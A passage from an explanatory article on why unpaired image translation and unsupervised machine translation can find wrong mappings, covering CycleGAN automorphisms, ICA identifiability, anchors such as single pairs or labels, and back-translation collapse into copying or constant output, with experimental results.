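Automorphisms that change images only slightly therefore incur almost no penalty. A larger weight raises the limit, but it also penalises the translation itself, so the weight must stay small for translation between very different kinds of image.

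They measured the effect on two types of MRI brain scan, T1 and FLAIR, which show the same anatomy with different contrast. After training models with four identity weights, they mirrored the outputs left to right and calculated the loss again. They also compared the outputs with the patients' real scans using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher is better. These are the results, with PSNR for T1 to FLAIR:

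| Identity weight | Loss | Loss when mirrored | PSNR | PSNR when mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, mirroring raised the loss by only about a fifth, although it lowered PSNR by 8.4 decibels, which means roughly seven times the squared error. A mirrored scan puts a tumour on the wrong side of the brain. With the identity loss, mirroring multiplied the loss by between three and five. But the identity loss hardly improved the unmirrored translations, and raising its weight from 10 to 40 left their PSNR at 24.6. The researchers did the mirroring themselves, and the networks had evidently learned the correct orientation, so the experiment shows how weakly the objective penalises this error but not how often training produces it. Moriakov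 and colleagues still advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of image in critical work such as medicine.

### Shuffled sentences

Back-translation has no separate network comparing F's French with real French, so its round-trip objective permits even more solutions. Guerin and colleagues set out three cases in which a pair of translators satisfies it completely:

- The translation is accurate. "The cat sleeps" becomes "Le chat dort" and comes back.
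- The output lies outside the target language. F turns English into strings that no French speaker would recognise, and G turns the strings back into the right English.
- The output is French, but shuffled. F translates "The cat sleeps" as "Il pleut" and "It rains" as "Le chat dort", and G unshuffles them on the way back.

In practice, training also includes denoising, in which the model repairs damaged sentences within each language. This trains the part that writes French to produce real French, which makes the second case less likely. But Guerin and colleagues point out that denoising does not guarantee a correct translation either. Suppose the model's English half stores "cat" as code 1 and "dog" as code 2, while its French half stores "chien" as code 1 and "chat" as code 2. Each half can repair its own sentences perfectly. To translate, the model reads English into a code and writes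 that code out as French, so "cat" becomes code 1 and then "chien". Translating back turns "chien" into code 1 and then "cat".

Full distribution matching would rule out many shuffles, because "Il pleut" and "Le chat dort" are unlikely to be equally common. Real languages also have far more structure than word frequencies. If F swapped cats and dogs, its French would describe dogs purring and cats barking, even if the two words were equally common. Guerin and colleagues conjecture that back-translation succeeds because languages share rich patterns of meaning, and their experiments with artificial languages test simpler explanations. On this view, the objective still allows the shuffled solutions, as the sceptics argue, but similarities between the languages make the correct one easier to find.

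### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians knew of this ambiguity long before CycleGAN. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover separate sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones. It can recover the sources, apart from their order and scale, if each recording is a weighted sum of independent sources that don't follow a normal distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that ICA can't recover them if the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function and the samples are independent draws with no order in time. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) trace the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

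People's heights and weights are related. Each person's weight can be converted to a percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as two independent sources, and together they are enough to reconstruct the original data. The same method works starting from weight, or from the sum of height and weight, and each starting point gives a different pair of sources. One can also transform each source to follow any distribution, so knowing how the true sources are distributed doesn't help identify them.

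An autoencoder whose codes must follow a prescribed distribution faces the same difficulty. Its codes can have exactly that distribution and allow perfect reconstruction without matching the quantities that produced the data. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second way to construct false sources, by applying an automorphism to the true ones, as in the CycleGAN proof. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that many popular models assume Gaussian codes, and rotating these doesn't change their distribution. They find that the sources become recoverable, up to some harmless relabelling, when the data have suitable extra structure, such as dependence over time or an observed label that changes the sources' distribution.

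### Why training may avoid the wrong solutions

None of these proofs explains why unpaired image translation works as often as it does. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) address this question in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, using the example of a network that turns handbags into shoes of a similar style. The network could satisfy both the cycle loss and distribution matching even if it turned striped bags into checked shoes and checked bags into striped ones. They propose that this rarely happens because the extra swap makes the map more complicated, and a network of limited size learns the simplest map that fits.

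They measure complexity by the smallest number of layers that can compute a map. In their simplest example, the task is to map one line segment onto another, with points spread evenly along both. Infinitely many maps preserve the even spread, including ones that cut the segment into pieces and rearrange them. A network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of these maps, one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it.

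To test the idea on photographs, Galanti and colleagues varied the depth of a network that turned blond hair black. They measured how easily another network could tell the outputs from real photographs of people with black hair (the mismatch), and used a face-recognition network to measure how similar each output was to its input.

| Layers | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
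| Mismatch (lower is better) | 0.467 | 0.214 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| Similarity to the input face (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.287 | 0.240 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.087 |

Going from eight layers to ten barely changed the mismatch but cut similarity by more than half. The deeper networks produced equally convincing people with black hair who looked less like the people in the original photographs. The critical depth is less certain for turning men into women, because the paper gives the similarity at eight layers as 0.103 in one table and 0.280 in another.

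The cycle loss was unnecessary for some tasks. When trained with distribution matching alone, the networks changed faces sensibly and turned outline drawings into matching shoes, but they failed to find a meaningful map from handbags to shoes.

Galanti and colleagues also explain why simple wrong solutions should be scarce. If two simple maps both work, applying one and then the inverse of the other gives an automorphism with at most twice their complexity, so a shortage of simple automorphisms implies a shortage of simple solutions. Their formal version depends on an assumption about deep networks that nobody had proved. They searched for automorphisms by training networks to map a collection to itself while rewarding them for changing the images. Shallow networks still left the images unchanged, deeper ones altered the background colour, and even deeper ones found maps that did not recover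 the original images on the round trip. The search covered faces, shoes, handbags and drawings, so its results don't conflict with the digit permutations that Moriakov and colleagues found later.

The disagreement is therefore about whether smooth automorphisms are also simple. Rotating an image generator's input noise gives a smooth automorphism, but a network applying it to a photograph would have to work out the noise, rotate it and generate a new photograph. That may take many more layers than changing someone's hair colour. Permuting ten digits is presumably easier.

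Depth is part of the explanation, but the starting point also matters. Wang and Lin (2018), in *CycleGAN with Better Cycles*, trained a CycleGAN on zebras and horses for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. By the third epoch it was returning its inputs almost unchanged, and by the tenth it was turning the yellow grass around zebras into the greener grass common in the horse photographs. A network that begins by leaving the animal where it is can more easily change its coat than replace it with a different animal in a different pose.

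De Bézenac and colleagues tested how initialisation affects CycleGAN on simple artificial data. When they set the scale of the network's initial random parameters to 0.01, CycleGAN recovered the correct pairs. With a scale of 1, it failed to recover them, although the objective was the same. They interpret CycleGAN's usual behaviour as a form of optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. For continuous distributions and many ways of measuring movement, including squared distance, this problem has exactly one solution. In the brightness example, the average squared change is 2,500 for the correct map and 3,400 for the reflected one, so minimising it selects the correct map.

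A cycle loss can also keep training stuck at a poor solution. At the sixth epoch, Wang and Lin saw a pair of networks inverting colours in both directions, each undoing the other's inversion. The images were unrealistic, so distribution matching still penalised them and the pair was not a degenerate minimum. But if one network stopped inverting, the round trip would fail, and Wang and Lin judged that training was unlikely to escape.

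### When the simplest map is the wrong one

A preference for small changes helps only when the intended translation is a small change. De Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN learned a satisfactory map when the target distribution was a shifted copy of the source, but paired the points wrongly when the copy was also rotated.

De Bézenac and colleagues built a clearer example from handwritten digits. In the first domain, 0s appear on the left of the image and 1s on the right. The second domain reverses these positions. A translator can either keep the position and change the digit, or keep the digit and move it across. CycleGAN consistently kept the position, scoring 99.9 per cent when the goal was to keep the position and 0 per cent when the goal was to keep the digit. Nothing in the two collections determines which goal is correct. To get a network to move the digits, the researchers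 trained a classifier to recognise position and excluded the features the classifier used from the transport cost. The network then kept the digit and put it in the right place 83.4 per cent of the time, but this method needed position labels that the original task didn't supply.

Sometimes two maps are equally simple. Reversing the line segment takes no more layers than preserving its order, and Galanti and colleagues connect this to an earlier system that sometimes mapped cars in one pose to cars in the mirrored pose. In other cases the bias favours the wrong map. If the intended translation turns photographs into negatives, a method that minimises the change in brightness will wrongly keep dark areas dark. If the target collection contains upside-down digits, an unchanged 6 is a convincing upside-down 9.

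The argument that a preference for simple mappings will select the right one is also easier to make for images than for languages. A horse and its zebra counterpart share most of their pixels, so a small change is usually a sensible one. But turning "dog" into "chien" is no smaller a change in spelling than turning it into "chat", so if the correct dictionary is simpler than the alternatives, that has to come from the way words combine.

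## The case that a little outside information is enough

People who rely on anchors accept that round trips and distribution matching leave wrong solutions, but argue that a little outside information is often enough to eliminate them.

### One pair on a line

Suppose the inputs and outputs both follow a standard normal distribution, and the correct map leaves every number unchanged. As in the brightness example, a reflection fits equally well, this time by sending x to −x. One correct pair, such as an input of 1 with an output of 1, rules out the reflection, which would turn 1 into −1. Any other correct pair would also work, except the one at 0, where the two maps agree.

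Shrestha and colleagues prove that only two smooth maps fit. Once each number is converted to its percentile, the points spread evenly from 0 to 1. Stretching any part of this range to twice its length would halve the density of points there, so the map's slope has to be 1 or −1 everywhere. A smooth map can't switch between the two, so it either keeps the order of the points or reverses it. The same holds for any continuous distribution of a single quantity, with the median in place of 0.

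A pair is one of four main kinds of anchor, and each of them can rule out the reversal.

| Anchor | What somebody supplies | How it rules out x → −x |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | An input with its correct output | The reversal contradicts the pair |
| Labels | A group for every item in both collections | If group A averages 0.5 on both sides, the reversal gives it an average of −0.5 |
| Prior | A model of which outputs are plausible | If real outputs rise slowly and fall quickly over time, reversed ones fall slowly and rise quickly |
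| Starting point | A map that is already roughly right | From x → 0.5x, training would have to pass through x → 0, which gives every input the same output |

Pairs, labels and priors make the reversal score worse than the correct map. A good starting point leaves the reversal as a degenerate minimum, in the hope that training never reaches it. Unsupervised translation often depends on such a starting point. Aharon and colleagues note that earlier studies typically began with models that had learned some translation ability in pretraining. Without it, their own models often failed, either by producing the constant output described earlier or by copying the input.

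### From a line to images

With two or more quantities, a single pair rules out much less. For example, if a round cloud of points is made up of concentric rings, a map can rotate each ring by a different angle without changing the distribution. If the map leaves the ring containing the anchor in place, it agrees with the pair but can still misplace almost every other point.

Shrestha and colleagues exclude such maps by assuming that each output depends on only a few inputs. Their theorem has four assumptions:

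- The correct map is deterministic, smooth and reversible, so each input has exactly one correct output and each output comes from exactly one input.
- For every input, there is a group of outputs that have that input, and no other, in common. This holds if output 1 depends on inputs 1 and 2, output 2 on inputs 2 and 3, and output 3 on inputs 3 and 1. It fails if every output depends on everything.
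- The outputs respond differently enough at different data points to reveal this pattern.
- Somebody supplies at least one exactly correct pair, whose input comes at random from the data.

Among the reversible maps that match the distribution and fit the pair, the method then chooses the one with the fewest dependencies between outputs and inputs. Rotating the rings adds dependencies, because each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

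The proof has three steps:

1. Sparsity leaves only simple rearrangements. Using an earlier result from nonlinear ICA, Shrestha and colleagues show that any map with the fewest dependencies differs from the correct one only by shuffling the input coordinates and stretching each one separately.
2. Distribution matching limits the stretching. Each stretched coordinate must have the right distribution, and by the one-dimensional argument only two smooth ways of stretching it achieve this. With D coordinates, at most D! × 2ᴰ candidates remain, which is 8 for two coordinates and about 3.7 billion for ten.
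3. The pair eliminates the wrong candidates. Suppose its input is at the 20th percentile of one coordinate and the 70th of the other. The seven wrong candidates for two coordinates move this point to (80, 70), (20, 30), (80, 30), (70, 20), (30, 20), (70, 80) or (30, 80). A wrong candidate can fit the pair only by coincidence, for example if a reversed coordinate lies exactly at its median, and for a random pair this has zero probability.

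In a two-dimensional test, one pair reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. Shrestha and colleagues then trained a network to rotate handwritten digits by 90 degrees, again with one pair. Counting every dependency between pixels would take too long, so they slightly changed about a tenth of the pixels and penalised the total change in the output. The table gives the typical difference per pixel from the correct image.

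| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.50 |
| With the sparsity penalty | 0.63 |
| With one pair | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.20 |

The pair didn't help by itself, as the example of the rings suggests. Shrestha and colleagues saw the same pattern when they translated between two kinds of measurement of lung cancer cells: a single pair made a meaningful difference only when combined with the sparsity penalty. Matched measurements are scarce in that setting because measuring a cell destroys it.

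Like the pair, the sparsity assumption is outside information, because somebody has to know that it suits the task. It reduces infinitely many candidates to a finite number. It suits rotation unusually well, since each pixel of a rotated image depends on just one pixel of the original. Other assumptions can serve a similar purpose. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees*, for instance, requires a particular kind of minimal change between domains.

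One pair was also too few for a harder task, turning outline drawings into photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees. On a measure of perceived difference from the correct photograph, where lower is better, the method scored 0.400 with one pair, 0.390 with two, 0.379 with five and 0.320 with ten. With one pair, it beat CycleGAN, which scored 0.65, but not the best method without pairs or shoe labels, which scored 0.39. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for more pairs to dependencies that are only approximately sparse and to imperfect training. Ten pairs are still very few compared with the nearly 50,000 images in the collection.

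### Labels instead of pairs

An earlier method needs a label for every training image, but not pairs or sparsity. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) use these labels to sort both collections into corresponding groups, such as the ten digits, and require a single map to match the distributions within every group.

Suppose half the photographs in a collection are indoor scenes with an average brightness of 80, half are outdoor scenes with an average of 120, and both groups have the same bell-shaped spread. Reflecting brightness around 100 preserves the overall distribution but gives the indoor scenes an average of 120. No reflection preserves both groups, because preserving the indoor group requires reflecting around 80, which moves the outdoor average to 40.

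Shrestha and Fu's general condition is that for any two separate regions of the data, at least one group must have a different share of its members in each. If any two groups fail to meet this condition with probability at most ρ, then I groups identify the correct map with probability at least

1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2)

The exponent is the number of pairs of groups. With ρ = 0.5, the guarantee is 50 per cent for two groups, 87.5 per cent for three and 99.9 per cent for five. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, which is optimistic when the same group belongs to several pairs.

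*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* notes that two groups can be enough, but only if they differ in every respect that matters. Suppose every digit slants left as often as right, with the same distribution of angles in both directions. A map could then reverse the slant of every digit while keeping its identity, and the digit labels would not reveal the error. Shrestha and Fu prove that small violations of this condition cause only small errors. If the regions that the labels can't distinguish are at most r across, and the correct map stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the error is at most 2rL. Left-slanting and right-slanting digits may be far enough apart that this bound still allows a large error.

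The labels worked well in Shrestha and Fu's experiments. On the rotated digits, the perceptual difference was 0.11 with digit labels and 0.19 with coarser labels for shapes such as lines and circles, while the other methods scored 0.25 or more. On the rotated shoes, four labels (shoes, sandals, slippers and boots) gave 0.29, slightly better than ten pairs with the sparsity penalty. For translating celebrity photographs into cartoon faces, they used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to supply missing labels for hair colour. This saves labour, but it adds outside information, because CLIP has already been trained to recognise things like black hair.

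With one group, the method is ordinary distribution matching. As the groups get smaller, labels become more like pairs, and Shrestha and Fu show that the method becomes supervised training when each group contains one item from each side.

### A prior over plausible messages

Distribution matching requires the two collections to cover the same subjects, which is sometimes unrealistic. Sperm whale calls translated into English wouldn't resemble ordinary English text, because whales don't discuss subjects such as smartphones, but the translations should still make sense. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) replaces distribution matching with a prior, a model that gives each possible translation a probability according to how plausible it is.

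A language model can supply the prior, and a prompt can adapt that prior to the speaker. Without a prompt, GPT-3 assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of the same sentence about a giant squid. With the prompt "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence was more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger sentence.

The theory assumes that the correct translator belongs to a known family of one-to-one translators, and that the prior gives every correct translation a nonzero probability. The method chooses the translator whose translations have the highest total probability under the prior. It needs no reconstruction loss, because a one-to-one translator never loses information.

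Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a fact about two things, such as which animal eats which, and a translator is a dictionary. Suppose the Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" appears in all of them, so it probably means "eat". If sharks are the only animals in the English sentences that eat their own kind, "siarc" is probably "shark". Then "eog" is salmon, the other animal that sharks eat, and "bennog" is herring, which salmon eat.

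For random facts of this kind, the proportion of mistranslated sentences is, up to a constant factor, at most

log n / (α²k) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of English words, r the number of words in the source language, k the average number of facts about each source word, m the number of source sentences, and α the agreement between the two sets of facts, from 0 to 1. Collecting more text reduces only the part that contains m. The rest falls when the language expresses more facts about each word, so doubling k halves it. A richer language is easier to translate because each word has to fit more facts at once.

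The formula is more useful for identifying what affects the error than for predicting its size. Even with 10,000 words on each side, complete agreement and unlimited text, the theorem's explicit constants guarantee only that the error is at most about 40 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial languages with up to ten words, searching every dictionary. The error fell as the source vocabulary grew and as the two sets of facts agreed more closely.

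Their other model has no words or grammar, only whole sentences, and a random fraction α of the possible translations is nonsense. A rough calculation gives the main result. If a translator is wrong on a fraction ε of sentences, each sentence has about an αε chance of exposing it by coming out as nonsense. The translator therefore survives m sentences with a probability of about e^(−αεm). With N candidates, the bad ones have probably all gone once αεm exceeds the natural logarithm of N, so the error of any survivor is at most about

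ln N / (αm)

With a million candidates, 10 per cent nonsense and 10,000 sentences, the bound is 1.4 per cent. Supervised training on correct pairs has a similar bound without α, so in this example training without pairs needs roughly ten times as much text.

The number of distinct sentences in the language limits m, since repeated sentences provide no new evidence. Recordings of an animal with only 100 different calls would give no useful guarantee in this example, however long they ran. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The advantage of a complex language also depends on the translator staying relatively simple. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that it can, because translation doesn't require knowing that calves nurse from their mothers, whereas writing realistic text does.

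Both models require an exhaustive search for the best candidate, and the theory doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. The one-to-one assumption also matters. If the input is a sound recording, text can't preserve all of it, so Goldwasser and colleagues propose minimising the average of

−log P(y) − (1/λ) · log G(x|y)

where P is the prior and y = F(x). If λ is very large, the best translator ignores its input and always produces the most plausible message, which might be "Hello". Dual learning's reward has the same two parts, with λ at about 0.005. The prior and the round trip therefore complement each other, because plausibility alone permits an empty message and reconstruction alone permits a meaningless one.

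### When several answers are correct

Real translation isn't one-to-one. "You are late" and "You're late" can each become "Tu es en retard" or "Vous êtes en retard". Similarly, aerial photographs show cars and shadows that a street map leaves out, so many photographs correspond to the same map. If training requires the photograph to be recoverable from the map, F has to preserve information about the cars somewhere in the map.

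*Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) calls cycle consistency too strong a constraint when one image has several valid translations. Its method adds a separate code for style and requires the round trip to work only for the image and style together. Shrestha and Fu acknowledge that their analysis would need significant revision to cover such cases, and the single-pair theorem also assumes that each input has only one valid translation. A pair may still determine what both sides share, such as which animal a sentence is about, but neither theorem proves this.

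### When the anchor is wrong

If somebody mistakenly pairs 1 with −1 in the one-dimensional example, training settles on the reversal. The loss is still zero, because Moriakov and colleagues proved that altering a perfect solution by an automorphism gives another perfect solution. A mistaken pair of 1 with 0.4 is easier to notice. Neither smooth map fits it, so the loss can't reach zero with either one, although a flexible network might bend its map to fit the bad point.

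The most dangerous mistakes are therefore consistent ones that match an automorphism, such as a word list that swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout. People may be especially prone to these mistakes because they tend to confuse similar things that appear in similar contexts. The single-pair theorem covers only exact pairs. Shrestha and Fu report that their method tolerates some noisy or wrong labels, but swapping these two labels throughout one collection would match every cat with a dog.

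A prior can't catch every mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A warm start on false explanations raises the same concern if the backward map learns to reconstruct the input from them. A few correct pairs kept out of training would expose any of these errors, even when the reconstruction loss is zero.

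## When back-translation succeeds and when it collapses

Learning to translate without any translated sentences is a severe test of all three views, because the training data contain no correct translations to anchor the model. Since 2017, researchers have built usable systems this way for related languages such as English and French. For more distant languages, the same method has often produced copies of the input or fluent sentences with the wrong meaning.

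### The standard recipe

In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues trained a model with one encoder for both languages and a separate decoder for each. The encoder started from word vectors, lists of numbers that ideally place words with similar meanings close together, even across languages. These vectors can be learned from unpaired text alone. Each round of training had one small batch of denoising in each language, then one of back-translation in each direction, using translations the model had just produced.

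*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) described a similar system with an extra network that pushed the encoder to represent the two languages alike. The system scored 32.8 BLEU on image captions, which are short and simple, and 15.1 on a standard English–French test. Later systems started from language models pretrained on both languages. *Cross-model Back-translated Distillation for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Nguyen, Joty and colleagues, 2021) reported 38.2 BLEU from English to French and 36.3 from English to Romanian.

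Denoising teaches the decoder to put words in the right order by having it repair scrambled sentences. A model that starts from word vectors tends to translate word by word, so its French keeps English word order. Back-translation then trains the reverse direction on this French, which discourages reordering and makes the next batch of translations worse. However, denoising also rewards copying, because its input and output are in the same language. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, gradually reduced the weight of denoising to zero during training, because once a model has learned to reorder words, further denoising might make it worse at translating undamaged sentences.

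### Copying

One of the two failures that Aharon and colleagues saw in models with little ability to translate was copying. Suppose F and G both return their input unchanged:

1. F "translates" the real English sentence "The cat sleeps" as "The cat sleeps".
2. G trains on the pair, with "The cat sleeps" as both input and target. It already copies, so the loss is zero and nothing changes.
3. G "translates" the real French sentence "Le chat dort" as "Le chat dort".
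4. F trains on that pair, again with zero loss.

A model that copies imperfectly will get better at copying, because the pairs it generates have nearly the same sentence on both sides. F is supposed to translate from English, but in step 4 its input is French. As long as G copies, F never trains on English input, so nothing corrects what it does with English.

Copying is a degenerate minimum, and in real languages it can have a lower loss than correct translation. "You are late" and "You're late" can both become "Tu es en retard", so G can't reliably recover the original. If the two English sentences are equally common, the loss is 0.69 for correct translation and zero for copying. Kim and colleagues make the more general point that translation can remove information that copying preserves.

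### Constant output

The other failure is a translator whose output doesn't depend on its input. The following example shows how a weak translator can end up this way. Suppose English consists of "It rains" (60 per cent of sentences) and "It snows" (40 per cent), and French has "Il pleut" and "Il neige" in the same proportions. F starts out only slightly better than chance. It translates "It rains" as "Il pleut" 65 per cent of the time, and "It snows" as "Il pleut" 55 per cent of the time. From 100 English sentences, F produces these pairs:

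| | "Il pleut" | "Il neige" |
|---|---|---|
| "It rains" | 39 | 21 |
| "It snows" | 22 | 18 |

After learning from these pairs, G gives "It rains" a probability of 39/61 (64 per cent) as the translation of "Il pleut" and 21/39 (54 per cent) as the translation of "Il neige". If G always chooses the most probable translation, it will translate both sentences as "It rains".

F's next training pairs therefore all have "It rains" as the input, with "Il pleut" as the target 60 per cent of the time and "Il neige" the rest, which makes "Il pleut" the most probable translation. F gets no new examples of "It snows", for which "Il pleut" was already the most probable translation, so F now outputs "Il pleut" for everything. G can then do no better than give "It rains" a probability of 60 per cent every time. The loss settles at about 0.67, the entropy of the English sentences, although a correct pair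 of translators would reach zero.

Each model learned as much as it could from its data, but back-translation never corrects F for producing uninformative French. Sampling translations at random, instead of choosing the most probable one, would preserve F's weak signal in this example but would not strengthen it.

The same procedure leads to perfect translation if F starts out slightly more accurate. If F translates "It rains" correctly 70 per cent of the time and "It snows" 60 per cent of the time, 100 sentences give 42 correct and 18 incorrect pairs for rain, and 24 correct and 16 incorrect pairs for snow. G's most probable translation is now correct for both French sentences, so F then trains on correct pairs and the loss falls to zero.

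### A few random pairs

Aharon and colleagues prevent both collapses by mixing in a few random pairs, each an English sentence with an unrelated sentence in the other language. These pairs show the model which language to produce. They also give F real English inputs, which it lacks while both maps are copying, and this may be why so few are enough. But too many random pairs teach the model to ignore the input, because their targets are unrelated to it.

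Mixtures with 90 to 98 per cent back-translation worked well. Copying was common above that range, and constant output became more likely below it. Aharon and colleagues trained on ordinary text for 1,000 batches, then on a mixture with 98 per cent back-translation for another 2,000, and then on back-translation alone.

Avoiding collapse was not enough to produce good translations. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that could barely translate between English and Polish, started at about 0.2 BLEU and ended below 2 into Polish and between 4 and 6 into English. Random pairs rule out copying, but they contain no information about which Polish words match which English words. Qwen3-0.6B, which started at about 12 BLEU between English and French, needed no random pairs and reached about 22 into French and 26 into English.

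Several models can do somewhat better than one, presumably because they make different mistakes. Aharon and colleagues trained up to ten models, each with a different third language, and averaged their predictions to produce new training pairs. This raised the best model's chrF score by an average of 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.7 for translation into it. Nguyen and colleagues had one model translate each sentence and a different model translate it back, then trained a third model on the results. With smaller training sets, this added between 1 and 5 BLEU in most comparisons. Neither method would correct a mistake that all the models share.

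### Distance, subject matter and starting point

Kim and colleagues tested the standard recipe on five languages paired with English, using a model pretrained on both languages of each pair. These are the BLEU scores for supervised training on translated sentences and for unsupervised training on unpaired text:

| Language | Into English, supervised | Into English, unsupervised | From English, supervised | From English, unsupervised |
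|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 20.2 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 12.0 | 24.7 | 9.4 |
| Chinese | 26.2 | 1.5 | 39.6 | 2.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The unsupervised scores fall sharply as the languages become less like English. Language distance only partly explains the Chinese result, and lack of text can't explain it, because there were tens of millions of sentences. Most of the Chinese text was news from 1995 to 2008, while the English was more recent. When Kim and colleagues used only 1.7 million Chinese sentences, from 2008 to 2018, with an equal amount of recent English, the scores rose to 5.4 into English and 15.1 into Chinese.

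Changing the subject matter hurt easier pairs similarly. German-to-English scored 23.3 when the text in both languages was news, but 11.5 when the German text came from political documents. Russian-to-English fell from 11.9 to 2.3 after the same change. In the earlier example of French text by dog breeders, mismatched subject matter made distribution matching choose the wrong dictionary. Back-translation has no explicit distribution-matching term, but it evidently also depends on the two collections having similar regularities.

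To test how much the starting point matters, Kim and colleagues pretrained one model on 10,000 sentences and another on 20 million, then varied the amount of text used for the translation stage. The first model never became a reasonable translator, however much text they used, while 100,000 sentences were enough for the second to reach 20 BLEU. They conclude that back-translation can't recover from a poor start, as in the example of rain and snow.

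The outputs show several kinds of error, including copying. The Chinese system returned one Chinese sentence almost unchanged. The Russian system also copied its input, and its encoder received an explicit signal of which language each word came from. When Kim and colleagues removed this signal to make it harder for the decoder to detect that the input was Russian, the Russian-to-English score rose from 4.3 to 11.9.

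In a small experiment, Kim and colleagues created two "languages", one with single lowercase letters as its words and the other with single capitals. Copying a letter and changing its case both allow perfect reconstruction. When each capital started with the same vector as its lowercase counterpart, the model learned to change case in all 10 runs. When the vectors were unrelated, it did so in only 2 of 10. All 20 runs ended with zero reconstruction loss, so the starting point, not the objective, determined which solution they reached.

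German also provides an example of a partial swap. The system translated "Vier Karten" (four maps), the start of a headline about Munich, as "Eight things". It had learned that "vier" is a number, but numbers occur in much the same contexts, so it had little basis for choosing between four and eight. Kim and colleagues say that back-translation can't resolve such cases by itself.

These results don't support unsupervised training when even a modest number of translated pairs exist. For German, back-translation combined with 50,000 pairs beat the unsupervised system, which used 100 million sentences in each language. For Russian, 20,000 pairs were enough.

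### The right language with the wrong meaning

Forcing the model to write in the correct language would be enough if copying were the only problem. Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT* with a language discriminator, a small classifier that identifies the language the decoder is about to produce. The classifier learns during denoising, when the output language is known. During back-translation, the classifier stays fixed and its loss is used to update the translator. The classifier examines only the decoder's state before the first word, because that word strongly influences the rest of the sentence.

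On a small collection of image captions, the results were dramatic. The table shows English-to-German translation with different weights on the classifier's loss:

| Weight | BLEU | Share of output copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 15.78 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 25.91 | 14% |
| 1 | 27.96 | 12% |
| 100 | 20.66 | 12% |

Without the classifier, the back-translation loss fell quickly even as copying increased, so the problem was not visible in the loss curve. When the classifier was weighted too heavily, the model made new errors, such as translating "man" as "Frau" (woman).

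The method helped much less with distant languages. In news translation between English and Kazakh, copying fell from 57 to 42 per cent of the output, but BLEU rose only from 1.80 to 2.03 into Kazakh and from 1.59 to 1.70 into English. The original system copied a Kazakh sentence meaning "Actually, I have no objection", while the new one translated it as "I have no idea". Another sentence, about people working in agriculture, became one about family members who had been in the area for two years.

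Liu and colleagues conclude that the model lacked information about both which language to write in and which words correspond. For the captions, it already had enough information about the words and only needed help with the output language. For Kazakh, correcting the language revealed that the meaning was also wrong. The classifier slightly lowered the scores for news translation between English and German or Russian, where copying was less severe.

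### Translation between invented languages

Real languages differ in many ways at once, so Guerin and colleagues built artificial ones. Each had 1,374 invented words and a simple grammar with six switches for word order, such as whether the subject comes before the verb. They generated 100,000 sentences in each language separately, then trained a 2018 model by denoising and back-translation. Because they knew the correct dictionary and grammar, they could score every translation.

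When the two languages were identical, the model scored above 97 BLEU. With the same words but one grammatical switch changed, scores ranged from 41 to 99. The largest drop came from reversing the subject and the verb phrase, which moves words the furthest. The results were far worse when the languages had different words. The table covers languages with the same grammar and, except in the first row, a new vocabulary:

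| What the languages shared, or what the researchers supplied | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The same words | 98.8 |
| Grammar only | 2.5 |
| 30% of the words | 23.0 |
| Matching word frequencies | 10.1 |
| A complete dictionary | 72.1 |
| 1,000 translated sentence pairs | 96.0 |

With four other grammars, a new vocabulary also led to translation scores below 7, yet round trips scored above 70 in every case. The training therefore largely succeeded at reconstruction but failed at translation.

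The mistakes were also consistent. Guerin and colleagues measured how much the model's translation of each word varied across sentences. For nouns, the variation was 0.05 bits, compared with 7.3 for random choices among nouns. The model had settled on a single translation for nearly every word, usually the wrong one. It also often translated nouns as nouns and verbs as verbs. Ordinary training had produced the shuffled dictionary that sceptics describe, without anyone constructing it by hand.

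In the experiment, shared words such as names and numerals did little to help the model work out the rest of the vocabulary, although they are a common explanation for the success of unsupervised translation. They made up 92 per cent of the words that the model ever translated correctly.

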